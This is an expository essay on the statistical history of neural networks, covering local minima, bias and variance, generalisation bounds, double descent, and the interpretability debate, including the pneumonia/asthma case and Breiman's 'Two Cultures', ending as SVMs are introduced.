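LeCun's group noticed that local minima did not seem to do much harm in their own, larger networks. LeCun and three co-authors (1998) called this something of a theoretical mystery. They repeated a conjecture that when a network is bigger than its task requires, the extra dimensions give the algorithm ways around local minima.

Later work supports the conjecture but doesn't fully explain it. A point where every derivative is zero is a local minimum only if the landscape curves upwards in every direction. If it curves down in even one, the algorithm can reduce the error by moving that way. If each direction were an independent coin toss, the chance of an upward curve in both directions of a two-weight network would be one in four. With 1,000 weights it would be about one in 10³⁰¹. The directions are not independent, but Yann Dauphin and colleagues argued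 in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (2014) that something similar holds. They proposed that almost all flat points with high error are saddles, where some directions lead down, and that nearly all local minima have errors close to the lowest. They checked small networks on two image data sets and found that flat points with higher error did have more downward directions. Saddles can still slow training badly because the landscape around them is nearly level, and some of what people in the 1990s took for local minima may have been these plateaus.

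In *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks* (2015), Anna Choromanska and colleagues ran an experiment like Ripley's on a larger scale. They trained networks with between 25 and 500 hidden units on small images of digits, each from many random starts, and compared the test errors. The small networks' results varied a good deal and were sometimes poor. As the networks grew, the results clustered at a low error, so the starting point hardly mattered. The experiment is more persuasive than the accompanying theory, which relies on independence assumptions that the researchers acknowledged were unrealistic.

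Training a small network can end in a bad local minimum. In *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2018), Itay Safran and Ohad Shamir studied networks that learn from data generated by another network of the same size. The two-sigmoid simulation has the same set-up, but with noise and a different kind of hidden unit. Safran and Shamir proved that inferior local minima exist for networks with 6 to 20 hidden units, and in their experiments training often ended in one. This happened much less often when the learning network had slightly more hidden units than the network that generated the data.

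Large networks still reach different weights from different starting points, but their error rates differ much less. The trouble that Ripley and the other statisticians reported was real for the networks they used, which had two to eight hidden units and were trained on about a hundred cases. The remedy that later worked was to use a much larger network than the problem seemed to need, which they had been taught to avoid.

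## Why so many parameters looked like a statistical mistake

Statisticians avoided large networks because of something every regression course teaches: each extra parameter makes the fitted model less stable. In linear regression with N cases, p coefficients and noise of variance σ², the fitted values at the training inputs have an average variance of exactly

pσ²/N.

Estimating each coefficient adds σ²/N to the expected squared error, whether or not the coefficient is useful. When p reaches N, the model passes through every data point, noise included. Its error on a new observation at one of those inputs then combines the noise in the original observation with the independent noise in the new one, so the expected squared error is 2σ², twice the best possible. The error is usually much larger between the data points. A polynomial of degree nine can pass through any ten points, but if the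 points are noisy, it tends to swing wildly between them. With more parameters than cases, infinitely many settings fit perfectly, and the data provide no basis for choosing among them.

LeCun's digit network had 3,214 weights and only 320 training digits, or about ten weights for each digit. Neural network researchers shared the worry about having so many parameters. In *Dynamic Behavior of Constrained Back-Propagation Networks* (1989), Chauvin compared training a network to curve fitting and expected predictions on new cases to get worse as the network and its number of free parameters grew.

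### Bias, variance and noise

Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992), in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*, gave the worry its standard form. Suppose that y = g(x) + η, where g is the true function and η is noise with mean zero and variance σ². A training set D produces a fitted function f_D, and another training set would have produced a different one. Let f̄(x) be the average prediction at x over all training sets of the same size. The error on a new case is then a sum of three pieces:

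y − f_D(x) = η + [g(x) − f̄(x)] + [f̄(x) − f_D(x)].

Now square both sides and average over the noise and the training sets. The cross terms vanish, because the new noise averages to zero and has nothing to do with D, and because f_D averages to f̄ by definition. That leaves

expected squared error = σ² + [g(x) − f̄(x)]² + average of [f_D(x) − f̄(x)]²,

or noise plus squared bias plus variance. Bias is the error that remains after averaging over training sets, and variance measures how much the prediction depends on the particular training set.

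For example, let the true value at some x be 10 and the noise variance 1, and fit three models to four training sets each:

| Model | Four predictions | Squared bias | Variance | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid | 7, 8, 7, 8 | 6.25 | 0.25 | 7.5 |
| Intermediate | 8, 10, 9, 11 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| Very flexible | 6, 14, 8, 12 | 0 | 10 | 11 |

The very flexible model is right on average across training sets but has the largest error. An analyst has only one training set, so being right on average helps little.

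Geman and his co-authors tested their expectation that adding hidden units would move a network down this table. In their first experiment, a network had to decide whether a point lay above or below a wavy line. They trained it separately on each of 100 sets of 100 points. When the line completely determined a point's class, networks with 15 hidden units did best, but when points near the line could belong to either class, networks with a single hidden unit did best. This fits Friedman's observation that fitting the data closely is sensible when there is little noise.

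Geman and colleagues' second experiment used handwritten digits from 12 people, with a fifth of the pixels flipped at random to make the task harder. Each training set had 200 digits. A network with four hidden units performed best on new digits after about 100 training passes, then got worse on them while still improving on the training digits. As they added hidden units, bias generally fell and variance generally rose, except that variance dipped at the top of the range. Their largest network had 24 hidden units and 6,418 weights for 200 digits, so by the usual reasoning its variance should have been very high. They attributed the dip to incomplete training and their own early stopping, and did not pursue it.

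"Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma" (1992) argued that a general-purpose network has low bias because it can represent almost anything, and high variance for the same reason. Only more data can reduce the variance of such a network, so faster computers would not help. For hard problems of perception, according to the paper, sufficiently large training sets existed "only in theory". It proposed giving up generality and building the right assumptions into the model, and regarded finding those assumptions as a deeper problem than learning.

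### How many examples a network needs

Computer scientists had meanwhile tried to quantify the shortage. They measured a model's flexibility by its Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of points that the model can label in every possible way. A straight line in the plane can split three points (not all in a row) into two classes in all eight possible ways. It cannot split any four points in all sixteen ways, so its VC dimension is three. A perfect fit to three points is therefore no evidence that a line is the right model, because a line would have fitted any labels. A good fit starts to count as evidence only when the number of examples is well above the VC dimension.

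Baum and Haussler (1989), in *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?*, showed that for networks of on-off units the VC dimension is at most 2W log₂(eN), where W is the number of weights, N here is the number of hidden and output units, and e is 2.718. From this they derived a guarantee. If a network gets at least a fraction 1 − ε/2 of its training examples right, and there are at least

(32W/ε) × ln(32N/ε)

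of them, then it will almost certainly get at least 1 − ε of new examples right. They also proved a bound in the other direction: with fewer than some multiple of W/ε examples, any training method will sometimes fail on some problems. Dropping the constants and the logarithm gives a rule of thumb of W/ε examples, or ten examples per weight for 90% accuracy. The engineer Bernard Widrow had already suggested this rule from experience.

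The theorem covers networks with one output, so it can be applied to a version of LeCun's network that only decides whether an image is a 3. This version has 256 inputs, 12 hidden units and 3,097 weights. For 90% accuracy, the rule of thumb gives about 31,000 training digits and the full guarantee requires about 8.3 million, but LeCun had 320. The lower bound on the number needed, which has its own constants, is only about 960, nearly four orders of magnitude below the guarantee. Baum and Haussler called their constants crude and guessed that the number actually needed was close to the rule of thumb.

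Martin and Pittman, researchers at MCC, a computer-industry consortium in Austin, soon tested the rule on real data. In *Recognizing Hand-Printed Letters and Digits*, they trained networks on digits from bank checks and on hand-printed capital letters. Their digit networks with one hidden layer had 50 to 383 hidden units, and the largest had 142,103 weights. Ten examples per weight would have meant more than a million digits, but about 5,000 were enough for 90% accuracy. The smaller networks did no better than the larger ones. With the full training set of 35,200 digits, the best error rate was 4%, compared with 3.4% for a person who read the same test images.

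Martin and Pittman suggested two reasons. First, the theorem has to hold for the worst possible problem, and reading digits is presumably easier than that. Second, training by small steps from small starting weights probably reaches only a tiny share of the functions that a network could represent. The second suggestion turned out to be a good one. They stopped training at an error of 2–3%, which gives some protection against overfitting, but they saw no sign of overfitting when they trained for longer on large training sets.

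### Barron's bound

The strongest theoretical case for networks was a theorem about bias that Andrew Barron proved in 1993. The classical way to approximate a function of many inputs is to add up fixed terms such as polynomials or waves. For the class of functions Barron considered, the error of any such method can fall as slowly as (1/M)^(1/p), where M is the number of terms and p is the number of inputs. With ten inputs, halving the error can take 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as many terms. A network needs only four times as many hidden units, because Barron's bound on its root-mean-square error falls as 1/√M for any number of inputs, where M is now the number of hidden units.

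Barron's proof shows that every function in his class is an average over a possibly infinite population of hidden units, each of limited size. The average of M units drawn at random from that population typically differs from the full average by an amount proportional to 1/√M, much as a poll's error shrinks when its sample grows. Since random draws are that accurate on average, at least one set of M units must be at least as accurate. Fixed terms lack this advantage because the analyst has to choose them before seeing the function.

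The number of inputs has not gone away entirely. The constant V measures how much the function oscillates: split it into waves, multiply the size of each wave by its frequency, and add up the results. The theorem assumes that this total is finite, and for many natural families of functions it grows very fast with the number of inputs. It also assumes that there is no noise. When Barron added noise and a finite training set of N cases, his bound on the squared error became, apart from constants,

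V²/M + (Mp/N) × log N.

As hidden units are added, the first term, the bias, falls, but the second, the error from estimating roughly Mp weights, rises. So even the best result in favour of networks implied that an analyst with few cases should keep the network small.

### Building the structure in

Engineers had a practical answer, which was to keep the connections and cut the number of separate weights. LeCun's 1989 experiment included three more networks besides the two described earlier, and all five fitted the training digits perfectly:

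| Network | Connections | Weights | New digits right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hidden layer | 2,570 | 2,570 | 80.0 |
| 12 hidden units, fully connected | 3,214 | 3,214 | 87.0 |
| Two hidden layers, local connections | 1,226 | 1,226 | 88.5 |
| The same, with shared weights in the first layer | 2,266 | 1,132 | 94.0 |
| The same, with shared weights in both hidden layers | 5,194 | 1,060 | 98.4 |

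The last network is convolutional. Its first hidden layer has two 8 × 8 grids of units, and each unit takes input from a 3 × 3 patch of the image. All 64 units in a grid share nine weights but have their own intercepts, so the layer has 2 × 9 + 128 = 146 parameters. The second layer has four 4 × 4 grids. Each unit takes input from a 5 × 5 patch of both first-layer grids, and the layer has 4 × 50 + 64 = 264 parameters. Connecting ten outputs to all 64 of those units adds 650, for a total of 1,060.

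Weight sharing imposes the assumption that a stroke worth detecting in one corner of the image is worth detecting everywhere. This greatly reduces variance, and it adds little bias because the assumption is nearly true for digits. Le Cun and colleagues justified their postal-code network similarly, arguing that the constraints made correct generalisation more likely.

The difference between 87.0% and 98.4% accuracy is about 21 errors versus two or three on 160 new digits, which is too large to be luck. But the test favored the better network, which detects the same strokes at every position. All 480 images came from 120 drawings, each placed in four horizontal positions, and LeCun divided the images at random into training and test sets, so most test digits had a shifted copy in the training set. Martin and Pittman found a much smaller benefit on their bank-check digits. Local connections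 and shared weights cut one network from 62,210 weights to 4,857, but accuracy improved only slightly, and mainly when the training set was small.

Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat used the nearest-neighbour method, rather than a neural network, to argue for built-in structure. The method usually measured the distance between two images by counting the pixels that differ. They replaced this with a measure of how far one digit has to be bent to match the other, so a shift added nothing to the distance and a slightly tilted stroke added little. The original method had performed about as well as a backpropagation network, and the new version was clearly better than both.

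In 1994 Bienenstock and Geman used the same argument to doubt that a system could learn from examples to recognise objects from any angle. To recognise a chair, a system needs an internal description of it that hardly changes with pose, shape or lighting, and they judged that learning such descriptions was "nearly impossible with realistic training sets". They reasoned that statistical methods interpolate, which means they do well on new cases close to old ones. Digits are essentially one-dimensional strokes, so a few thousand examples cover most of the ways to write them. Objects vary in many ways at once, so ten angles, ten kinds of lighting, ten sizes and ten backgrounds make 10,000 combinations for a single chair. A designer would have to supply a description under which two views of the chair count as close, and Bienenstock and Geman wanted researchers to shift their effort from training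 to designing such descriptions.

The prediction proved wrong in the 2012 ImageNet contest, when a network with 60 million weights learned its descriptions of images from photographs. The argument still followed logically from what statisticians knew about variance. It was also partly right, because the 2012 network was convolutional, which means that some assumptions about images were built into its design.

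### Networks that should have overfitted

By the mid-1990s some people had noticed that large networks often did not overfit when expected to. In a short 1995 essay, "Reflections after Refereeing Papers for NIPS", Leo Breiman asked why heavily parameterised networks do not overfit the data, and what their effective number of parameters is. He had no answer, and complained that the theory in the papers he refereed rarely addressed such questions.

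In simple examples too, the number of parameters was evidently a much better guide to the behaviour of polynomials than to that of networks. A polynomial of order 20 fitted to noisy points from a sine curve swings far away from the curve, but a network with 50 hidden units trained on the same kind of data overfits hardly more than one with ten.

In 1996, Peter Bartlett of the Australian National University offered an explanation for why networks often did well with far fewer training examples than weights, and he published the full version in 1998. In *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important than…*, he noted that this success made bounds based on the VC dimension seem loose, and that those bounds use only the number of training cases a network gets right or wrong. But a network outputs a number, and training pushes that number well away from the dividing line between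 classes. A network that is right by a clear margin on most of its training cases has met a stricter standard than one that is merely right on them.

Bartlett then limited the size of the weights instead of their number. Let A be the largest allowed sum of absolute weights into any unit. For a network with one hidden layer, the gap between the error on new cases and the share of training cases without a clear margin is at most about

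(cA)³ × √(log p / N),

where c is a constant, p is the number of inputs and N the number of training cases. (This leaves out further logarithmic factors.) The number of hidden units does not appear. If A stays fixed, an analyst can add a million hidden units without weakening the guarantee. Doubling A, on the other hand, multiplies the required number of examples by 2⁶ = 64.

The intuition is that a network with small weights is nearly linear, however many hidden units it has. This gave practitioners a reason for weight decay and early stopping, which they already used and which both keep weights small. The idea should have appealed to statisticians, since ridge regression had long let them fit more coefficients than cases by penalising large coefficients. But Bartlett's bound was still far too loose to predict how accurate a particular network would be, and he offered it only as a plausible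 explanation.

### Fitting noise and still predicting well

The puzzle became harder to ignore once networks had millions of weights. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated it in *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2021, first circulated in 2016). They took a standard set of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes, replaced every label with a random one, and trained the usual networks with the usual settings. The networks fitted the random labels perfectly, but did no better than chance on new photographs because there was nothing to learn. When trained on the true labels, one of the same networks classified about 89% of new photographs correctly, and about 86% without weight decay or artificially altered training images.

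The number of weights and the VC dimension do not depend on the training labels, so neither can explain the difference between 86% test accuracy and chance. Weight decay cannot be the main reason either, since the network did nearly as well without it.

Researchers also found that test error peaks near the point where a model becomes large enough to fit the training data perfectly, then falls again as the model grows further, sometimes below its earlier minimum. In the textbook picture, test error only falls and then rises, and the analyst looks for the bottom of the U. The researchers called the new pattern double descent and found it in random forests and boosted trees as well as in neural networks.

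Linear regression shows how this can happen. Suppose the inputs are independent and normally distributed, with N = 100 cases and a noise variance of 1. When p is larger than N, let the analyst choose, among all the perfect fits, the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. The variance at new inputs is then p/(N − p − 1) before the peak and N/(p − N − 1) after it:

| Coefficients (p) | Variance |
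|---|---|
| 20 | 0.25 |
| 50 | 1.0 |
| 90 | 10 |
| 98 | 98 |
| 110 | 11 |
| 200 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 |

With 98 coefficients, the model can barely fit the noise, and only by using huge coefficients. With 1,000, there are so many ways to fit it that a tiny adjustment to each coefficient is enough. Gradient steps that start from zero lead to this small-coefficient solution without any added constraint. Geman and his co-authors came close to this idea in 1992, when they remarked that many polynomials fit the data if the degree is high enough, and that the training method determines which one the analyst gets. They counted this as a source of variance, but it can equally be a source of stability if the method reliably produces a well-behaved solution.

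In this example, the low variance comes with heavy bias, because the solution recovers on average only a fraction N/p of the true coefficients, or a tenth when p is 1,000. A very large model predicts well only if the training method favours the kind of pattern in the data. The peak is often small or absent when the analyst uses well-chosen weight decay or stops training early, which may be why few people in the 1990s saw one. The dip in variance at 24 hidden units could have been an early sign of the second descent, but it was based on only ten training runs.

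Researchers still disagree about whether any of this contradicts classical statistics. The split of error into noise, bias and variance is an algebraic identity, so no experiment can refute it, but experiments have contradicted the assumption that variance always rises with the number of parameters. *Thinking about statistical modeling, overfitting, and generalization error*, a 2023 discussion on Andrew Gelman's blog, began with a letter from a reader, Allister Bernard, who had assumed that some form of regularisation explained the success of oversized models until he read the random-label results. One possible reply is that the parameter count is the wrong measure of flexibility, and that the old U-shaped curve would return with a better one.

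In 2025 Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine-learning researcher at New York University, defended a strong version of this view in a paper called "Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different". He argued that older theory already covers both the random-label result and double descent. One such bound holds with 95% confidence for any model that a computer can describe in K bits, under a coding scheme fixed in advance:

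test error ≤ training error + √[(0.69K + 3)/(2N)].

Given a million training cases, a network with a million weights that compresses to 10,000 bits would have a test error at most six percentage points above its training error. A network that has memorised random labels can't be compressed that far, so the bound correctly places no useful limit on its test error. Wilson describes a large network as a very flexible model with a mild preference for simple solutions, much like a regression with many terms and a sensible penalty.

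The argument continued into 2026. The main difficulty with Wilson's position is that researchers cannot find out how far a network compresses until they have trained it. The bound explains why the trained network predicts well, but not why training produced a compressible solution when the same network could have memorised noise.

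## Why it mattered that no one could read a fitted network

Even a network that predicted well did not give statisticians most of what they wanted from a model. Efron (2020), in *Prediction, Estimation, and Attribution*, shows what they were used to getting. The data describe 812 very sick babies at a medical facility in Africa, of whom 207 died. Efron fitted a logistic regression to 11 measurements taken on arrival, each rescaled to have a standard deviation of 1. Three rows of the result are enough to show the idea:

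| Measurement | Estimate | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gestational age | −0.474 | 0.163 | 0.004 |
| Apgar score (a quick rating of a newborn's condition) | −0.583 | 0.110 | below 0.001 |
| Temperature | 0.015 | 0.124 | 0.905 |

If the other measurements stay the same, an extra standard deviation of gestational age multiplies the odds of death by e^(−0.474), or 0.62. The range within two standard errors is 0.45 to 0.86. The estimate for temperature is far smaller than its standard error, so the data provide no evidence that temperature matters once the other measurements are known. A doctor can compare each row with what she knows about premature babies and object if a sign looks wrong.

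Efron calls the first kind of information estimation and the second attribution. He distinguishes both from prediction, which this regression got wrong for 18% of the babies. He groups neural networks with random forests and several other methods as "pure prediction algorithms", which are designed directly for accuracy, to the neglect of estimation and attribution.

### What the weights do not reveal

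A fitted network has no row for gestational age. Each input has a separate weight into every hidden unit, and its effect on an output T is

∂T/∂xₗ = Σₘ βₘ σ′(α₀ₘ + αₘᵀx) αₘₗ.

The slope σ′ depends on all the inputs, so the effect of one input varies from case to case. Take a network with two hidden units:

T = 4σ(x₁ + 2x₂) − 4σ(x₁ − 2x₂).

The weight on x₁ is 1 in both units. But at x₁ = 1, the effect of x₁ is 4 × (0.045 − 0.197) = −0.61 when x₂ = 1, and +0.61 when x₂ = −1. If x₁ were the dose of a drug and T the risk of death, a larger dose would help one patient and harm another, and few people would guess this from the weights. A regression can include an interaction like this too, but the analyst enters it as a separate term with its own coefficient and standard error.

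The weights are also not identifiable, which means that no amount of data can determine them. The two trillion equivalent settings of a network with 12 hidden units, which differ only in the order and signs of the units, fit any data equally well. A weight of 3 in one fit may be −3 in the next, although no prediction has changed, so a standard error for that weight means little. The analyst can fix this particular problem by requiring every output weight to be positive and listing the hidden units in order of size.

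Some fits are different but equally good, and no convention removes them. In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) reported training a small network 100 times on simple data with three inputs. He found 32 distinct minima with about the same test error, and each gave a different picture of the data.

Significance tests are also unreliable here. To check whether a hidden unit is needed, a statistician would test whether its output weight βₘ is zero. But if βₘ is zero, the weights into that unit can take any value without affecting the predictions. The standard theory of such tests assumes that the data determine every parameter, so the usual p-value is wrong.

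When a network has few inputs, an analyst can plot the fitted function instead of interpreting the weights. *Epidemiologic Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks* did this for a case-control study, using two strong risk factors as inputs. The plots showed that three hidden units were too few to separate the cases fully from the controls. Most medical data sets have many more than two inputs, so the whole fitted function can't be plotted this way.

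Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman gave the standard view in their 2009 textbook. They wrote that black-box methods such as neural networks can be quite useful for pure prediction but are "far less useful for data mining", where people want to understand how the inputs relate to the outcome. They added that the difficulty of interpreting networks had limited their use in fields like medicine. The three did not hold this view out of dislike for algorithms, since Friedman had attended the NIPS conference throughout the 1990s.

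### The pneumonia case

The most often cited example comes from a mid-1990s project in Pittsburgh to find pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) compared eight methods on the records of 14,199 patients, 11% of whom had died, from 78 American hospitals. They fitted the methods to 9,847 of the records and tested them on the other 4,352. The network had eight hidden units and about 600 weights, and took 24 hours to train. The logistic regression used 20 measurements and nine interactions.

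Cooper and colleagues used each model to pick out the patients most likely to survive, then counted how many of them had died. Seven of the models could identify the safest tenth, about 435 patients, and none of those groups included more than two deaths. In the safest fifth, about 870 patients, the network's group had two deaths and the others had at least five. But the error rates of all eight models were within one percentage point of each other. Confirming a difference between logistic regression and another model would have taken some 450,000 patients on average.

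Eighteen years later, Rich Caruana, who had worked on the original study, described what happened next in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), written with Lou and other colleagues. The paper measures accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. On one pneumonia data set, the networks scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77, a wide gap. On the data set of 14,199 patients, the networks were ahead by only about 0.02. The project team nevertheless judged the networks too risky to use on patients and chose logistic regression instead.

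The reason was that one of the other methods, a program that learns if-then rules, had produced a rule that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying than other patients. The pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment reduced their risk of dying to below average.

Suppose that 5% of asthmatic patients die when treated in intensive care, but 20% would die at home. A model fitted to hospital records correctly estimates their risk at 5%, which puts them among the safest patients. A doctor who relied on the model would send them home, where their risk is 20%.

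Testing on new patients would not have exposed the error, because those patients came from the same hospitals and received the same care. Rating asthmatics as safe would have improved a model's score. The whole project depended on an assumption, which Cooper and colleagues had stated, that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home, and this was false for asthmatics.

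The logistic regression had the same fault, but the researchers could see its coefficient for asthma and change it. They could have repaired the network too, for instance by retraining it without the asthmatic patients, but they worried about patterns that nobody had found. Caruana and colleagues give the example that if pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, the network might have treated pregnancy as protective without anyone knowing.

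Later evidence suggests the worry was reasonable. For the 2015 paper, Caruana and his co-authors fitted the old data with a generalized additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each measurement and a few surfaces for pairs of measurements. A doctor can look at every curve. The model's AUC was 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest. The curves showed the asthma pattern again, but also a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which the original project had missed. Caruana suspected these patients, too, had received faster or more aggressive care. In a later talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, he said he believed the 1990s network had learned the chest pain pattern and a similar one for heart disease. The rule learner, although readable, had revealed neither pattern.

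Whether such a pattern is a fault depends on who is using the model. Caruana (2022) noted in the slides for another talk, *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, that the unrepaired model is a good one for health insurers. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die under the usual care, while a doctor wants to know what will happen if the care changes.

The historical evidence for this case is a little weaker than the argument drawn from it. The 1997 paper calls the black-box nature of networks a weakness, because it is hard to inspect what a network has learned or to add medical knowledge to it. But it mentions neither the asthma rule nor the decision to prefer logistic regression, so that part of the story rests on an account a participant gave about two decades later. The network was never used on patients, so nobody knows how much harm it would have done.

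### Rules and trees from trained networks

Some researchers tried to make networks readable after training. In *Using Neural Networks for Data Mining*, Craven and Shavlik wrote that data miners seldom used networks mainly because the models were incomprehensible and training took a long time. They thought both problems had solutions.

One approach was rule extraction, which translates hidden units into logical statements. Suppose a hidden unit has three yes-or-no inputs, each with a weight of 5, and an intercept of −8. Its value depends on how many of the answers are yes:

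| Number of yeses | Weighted sum | Value of the hidden unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −8 | 0.0003 |
| 1 | −3 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.999 |

The unit approximates the rule "at least two of the three". An extraction program finds such a rule for every unit and combines these rules into rules for the output.

This works well when the units' values stay close to 0 or 1. A unit that often takes values near 0.5 can't be translated well, and rounding it to yes or no changes the predictions. The search also takes a lot of computation. With 46 yes-or-no inputs there are 2⁴⁶, or about 70 trillion, combinations of answers, so the programs needed shortcuts or networks specially trained to make extraction easier.

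Another approach was to leave the weights alone and fit a decision tree to the trained network's predictions instead of the original outcomes. A tree normally runs short of data in its lower branches, because each split divides the remaining cases. But the network can label any input, so the analyst can generate as many extra cases as the tree needs. Craven and Shavlik's program Trepan did this. On several benchmark problems, its trees predicted better than trees fitted directly to the data, though somewhat less well than the networks.

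These methods produced readable summaries of networks, but each summary was a second model that could misrepresent the network. A tree that agreed with the pneumonia network on 95% of the test patients would disagree with it on about 218 of them. A small tree is also likely to leave out patterns that affect few patients, which are the ones a worried doctor would be looking for. If the tree were accurate enough to trust, the hospital could use it instead of the network.

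Medical researchers kept working on the problem. Dybowski and Gant's *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a book on clinical uses of networks, discussed the "so-called 'black-box' aspect", and other chapters covered rule extraction and confidence intervals. But network programs did not routinely report such rules or intervals, whereas logistic regression programs routinely reported a table of estimates and standard errors.

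### Breiman against Cox and Efron

Breiman thought statisticians who demanded readable models were asking for the wrong thing. In his 2001 paper "Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures", he estimated that 98% of statisticians began by assuming a random mechanism that produced the data. The other 2% treated the mechanism as unknown and looked for an algorithm that predicted well. He agreed that the most accurate models were hard to understand and gave his own random forests an F for interpretability. His biostatistician friends told him that "Doctors can interpret logistic regression" and would choose it over a more accurate black box.

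He answered that a readable model is informative only if it is accurate. He tried to show this using 19 measurements on each of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom had died. Predicting that every patient survived gave an error rate of 20.6%. Logistic regression lowered it to 17.4%, and a random forest to 12.3%.

Breiman then asked which measurements mattered. For the forest, he took patients left out of the fitting, shuffled the values of one measurement among them, and recorded how much the error rose. This doesn't require looking inside the model, so it works equally well for a neural network. Shuffling measurement 12 or 17 raised the error most. The two were highly correlated, and a forest given either one alone had an error rate of 14.3%. By the usual reading of the logistic regression coefficients, measurements 7 and 11 had seemed most important. But a logistic regression with only those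 two had an error rate of 22.9%, worse than predicting that everyone survives.

The difference between 17.4% and 12.3% is only about eight patients, and Breiman chose the example. Still, the result for measurements 7 and 11 should trouble anyone who reads regression tables with confidence.

The journal printed a reply by David Cox, the British statistician who had invented the standard regression model for survival times. Cox preferred to start from a scientific question and thought Breiman started from data. He accepted, "somewhat against the grain", that a black box may be best when the new cases arise under the same conditions as the old ones, as in short-term economic forecasts or flood warnings. But many predictions are about what happens when conditions change. Past cases can't directly show how many cancers the United States would avoid by cutting medical X-rays by 10%, for example,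 so the forecaster needs some understanding of the underlying process. Sending home pneumonia patients who would previously have been in hospital is the same kind of change, though Cox did not mention it.

Efron, in a second reply, wrote that even on rereading, the paper looked like an argument for "black boxes with lots of knobs to twiddle". He said the post office is happy with any method that reads addresses correctly, but the doctor who collected the hepatitis data also wanted to understand the disease. Efron also questioned what it means to call a measurement important. When he and a colleague had refitted their model to many resampled versions of the hepatitis data, measurement 12 or 17 appeared in 60% of the fits, but measurement 19 appeared almost as often, in 59%. He warned that new methods always look better than old ones, partly because researchers put less effort into tuning the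 old ones.

In his rejoinder, Breiman agreed with Cox that it is reasonable to combine a simple model with knowledge of the subject when the data don't address the question. He replied to Efron that the more accurately a model predicts, the more one can trust the variables it selects.

Accurate predictions don't prove that a model's explanation is correct, although Breiman was right that poor ones discredit it. An accurate model of the pneumonia data has to rate asthma as protective, and shuffling the asthma column would show only that the model uses it. Someone would still have to know that the asthma patients had received intensive care to interpret the result. Predictive accuracy is a sufficient test for a mail sorter, because acting on the answer doesn't change what the digit is, but not for a model that people will use to decide whom to treat.

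Many statisticians remained unconvinced. Bradic and Zhu (2021), in *Comments on Leo Breiman's paper "Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures"*, describe the original response to Breiman's paper as "slight optimism, some skepticism, and plenty of disbelief", and thought that deep learning had brought the field to the same crossroads again. Robert Kass, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon, wrote in his own *The Two Cultures*, twenty years after Breiman's paper, that his opinion of it had hardly changed. He thought Breiman had mistaken one component of science for the whole by making prediction primary and explanation secondary.

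Breiman and his critics argued in 2001 about whether accuracy was worth the loss of readability. In a less famous comment in the same discussion, Bruce Hoadley said that in his experience readable models were often just as accurate. He worked for Fair, Isaac, a credit-scoring company whose clients insisted on models they could understand, and which sometimes needed approval from lawyers and regulators. His simple additive model with 162 weights slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 on the same data.

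### The case for readable models since 2018

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, turned this observation into a general argument in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict, particularly when the data are structured and the inputs are meaningful quantities such as age or blood pressure. One of her reasons builds on Breiman's finding that many different models can predict about equally well. When they do, she argues, at least one of them is likely to be simple enough to read.

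Rudin's example is predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again. Some American courts used a proprietary score called COMPAS for this, and a list of three if-then rules based on age, sex and previous offences was about as accurate. She also objects to explaining a black box with a second, simpler model, which many newer tools do much as Trepan did. If the simpler model's predictions always matched the black box's, nobody would need the black box, and if they sometimes differ, people can't know when to trust the explanation.

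The argument is strongest for tabular data. The inputs to an image classifier are pixels, and no short list of rules about individual pixels will recognise a chair. Simple models can also become unreadable if they are large enough. Zachary Lipton asked in *The Myth of Model Interpretability* (KDnuggets, 2015) whether networks are uninterpretable in any way that logistic regression is not. Caruana's additive model for pneumonia had 56 terms, and a doctor could look through all of them. His model for predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days had more than 4,000, so he and his co-authors showed only the terms that mattered most for a particular patient.

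Neural networks regained their standing without becoming readable. The networks behind the chatbots of 2025 and 2026 have billions of weights or more, and researchers who study them rarely try to interpret individual weights. They look for patterns of activity across many hidden units that correspond to a recognisable concept, then trace how one pattern affects another. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic used this approach to follow some of the intermediate steps by which a language model answered questions, but they got a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In 2026, large networks still had no equivalent of the table in which Efron could read how gestational age affected a baby's chances.

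## How networks compared with support vector machines and tree ensembles

During the 1990s, analysts who were tired of neural networks gained two alternatives: the support vector machine (SVM) and the tree ensemble, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. Both could fit complicated patterns without a network's long and unreliable training, though neither was much easier to interpret.

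### Support vector machines

The SVM came from Bell Laboratories, where LeCun's group was training its digit networks. Bernhard Boser, a co-author of the 1989 paper on postal codes, published the main idea in 1992 with Isabelle Guyon and Vladimir Vapnik. Corinna Cortes and Vapnik extended it to overlapping classes in 1995.

If a straight line can separate two classes, usually infinitely many can, and a perceptron stops training at the first one it reaches. An SVM uses the line with the widest empty strip, or margin, on either side. The classes are coded as y = +1 and y = −1, and the boundary is the set of points where f(x) = βᵀx + β₀ equals zero. If every training case satisfies yᵢf(xᵢ) ≥ 1, the strip extends at least 1/‖β‖ on each side, where ‖β‖² is the sum of the squared coefficients. The smallest ‖β‖ that satisfies this condition therefore gives the widest strip.

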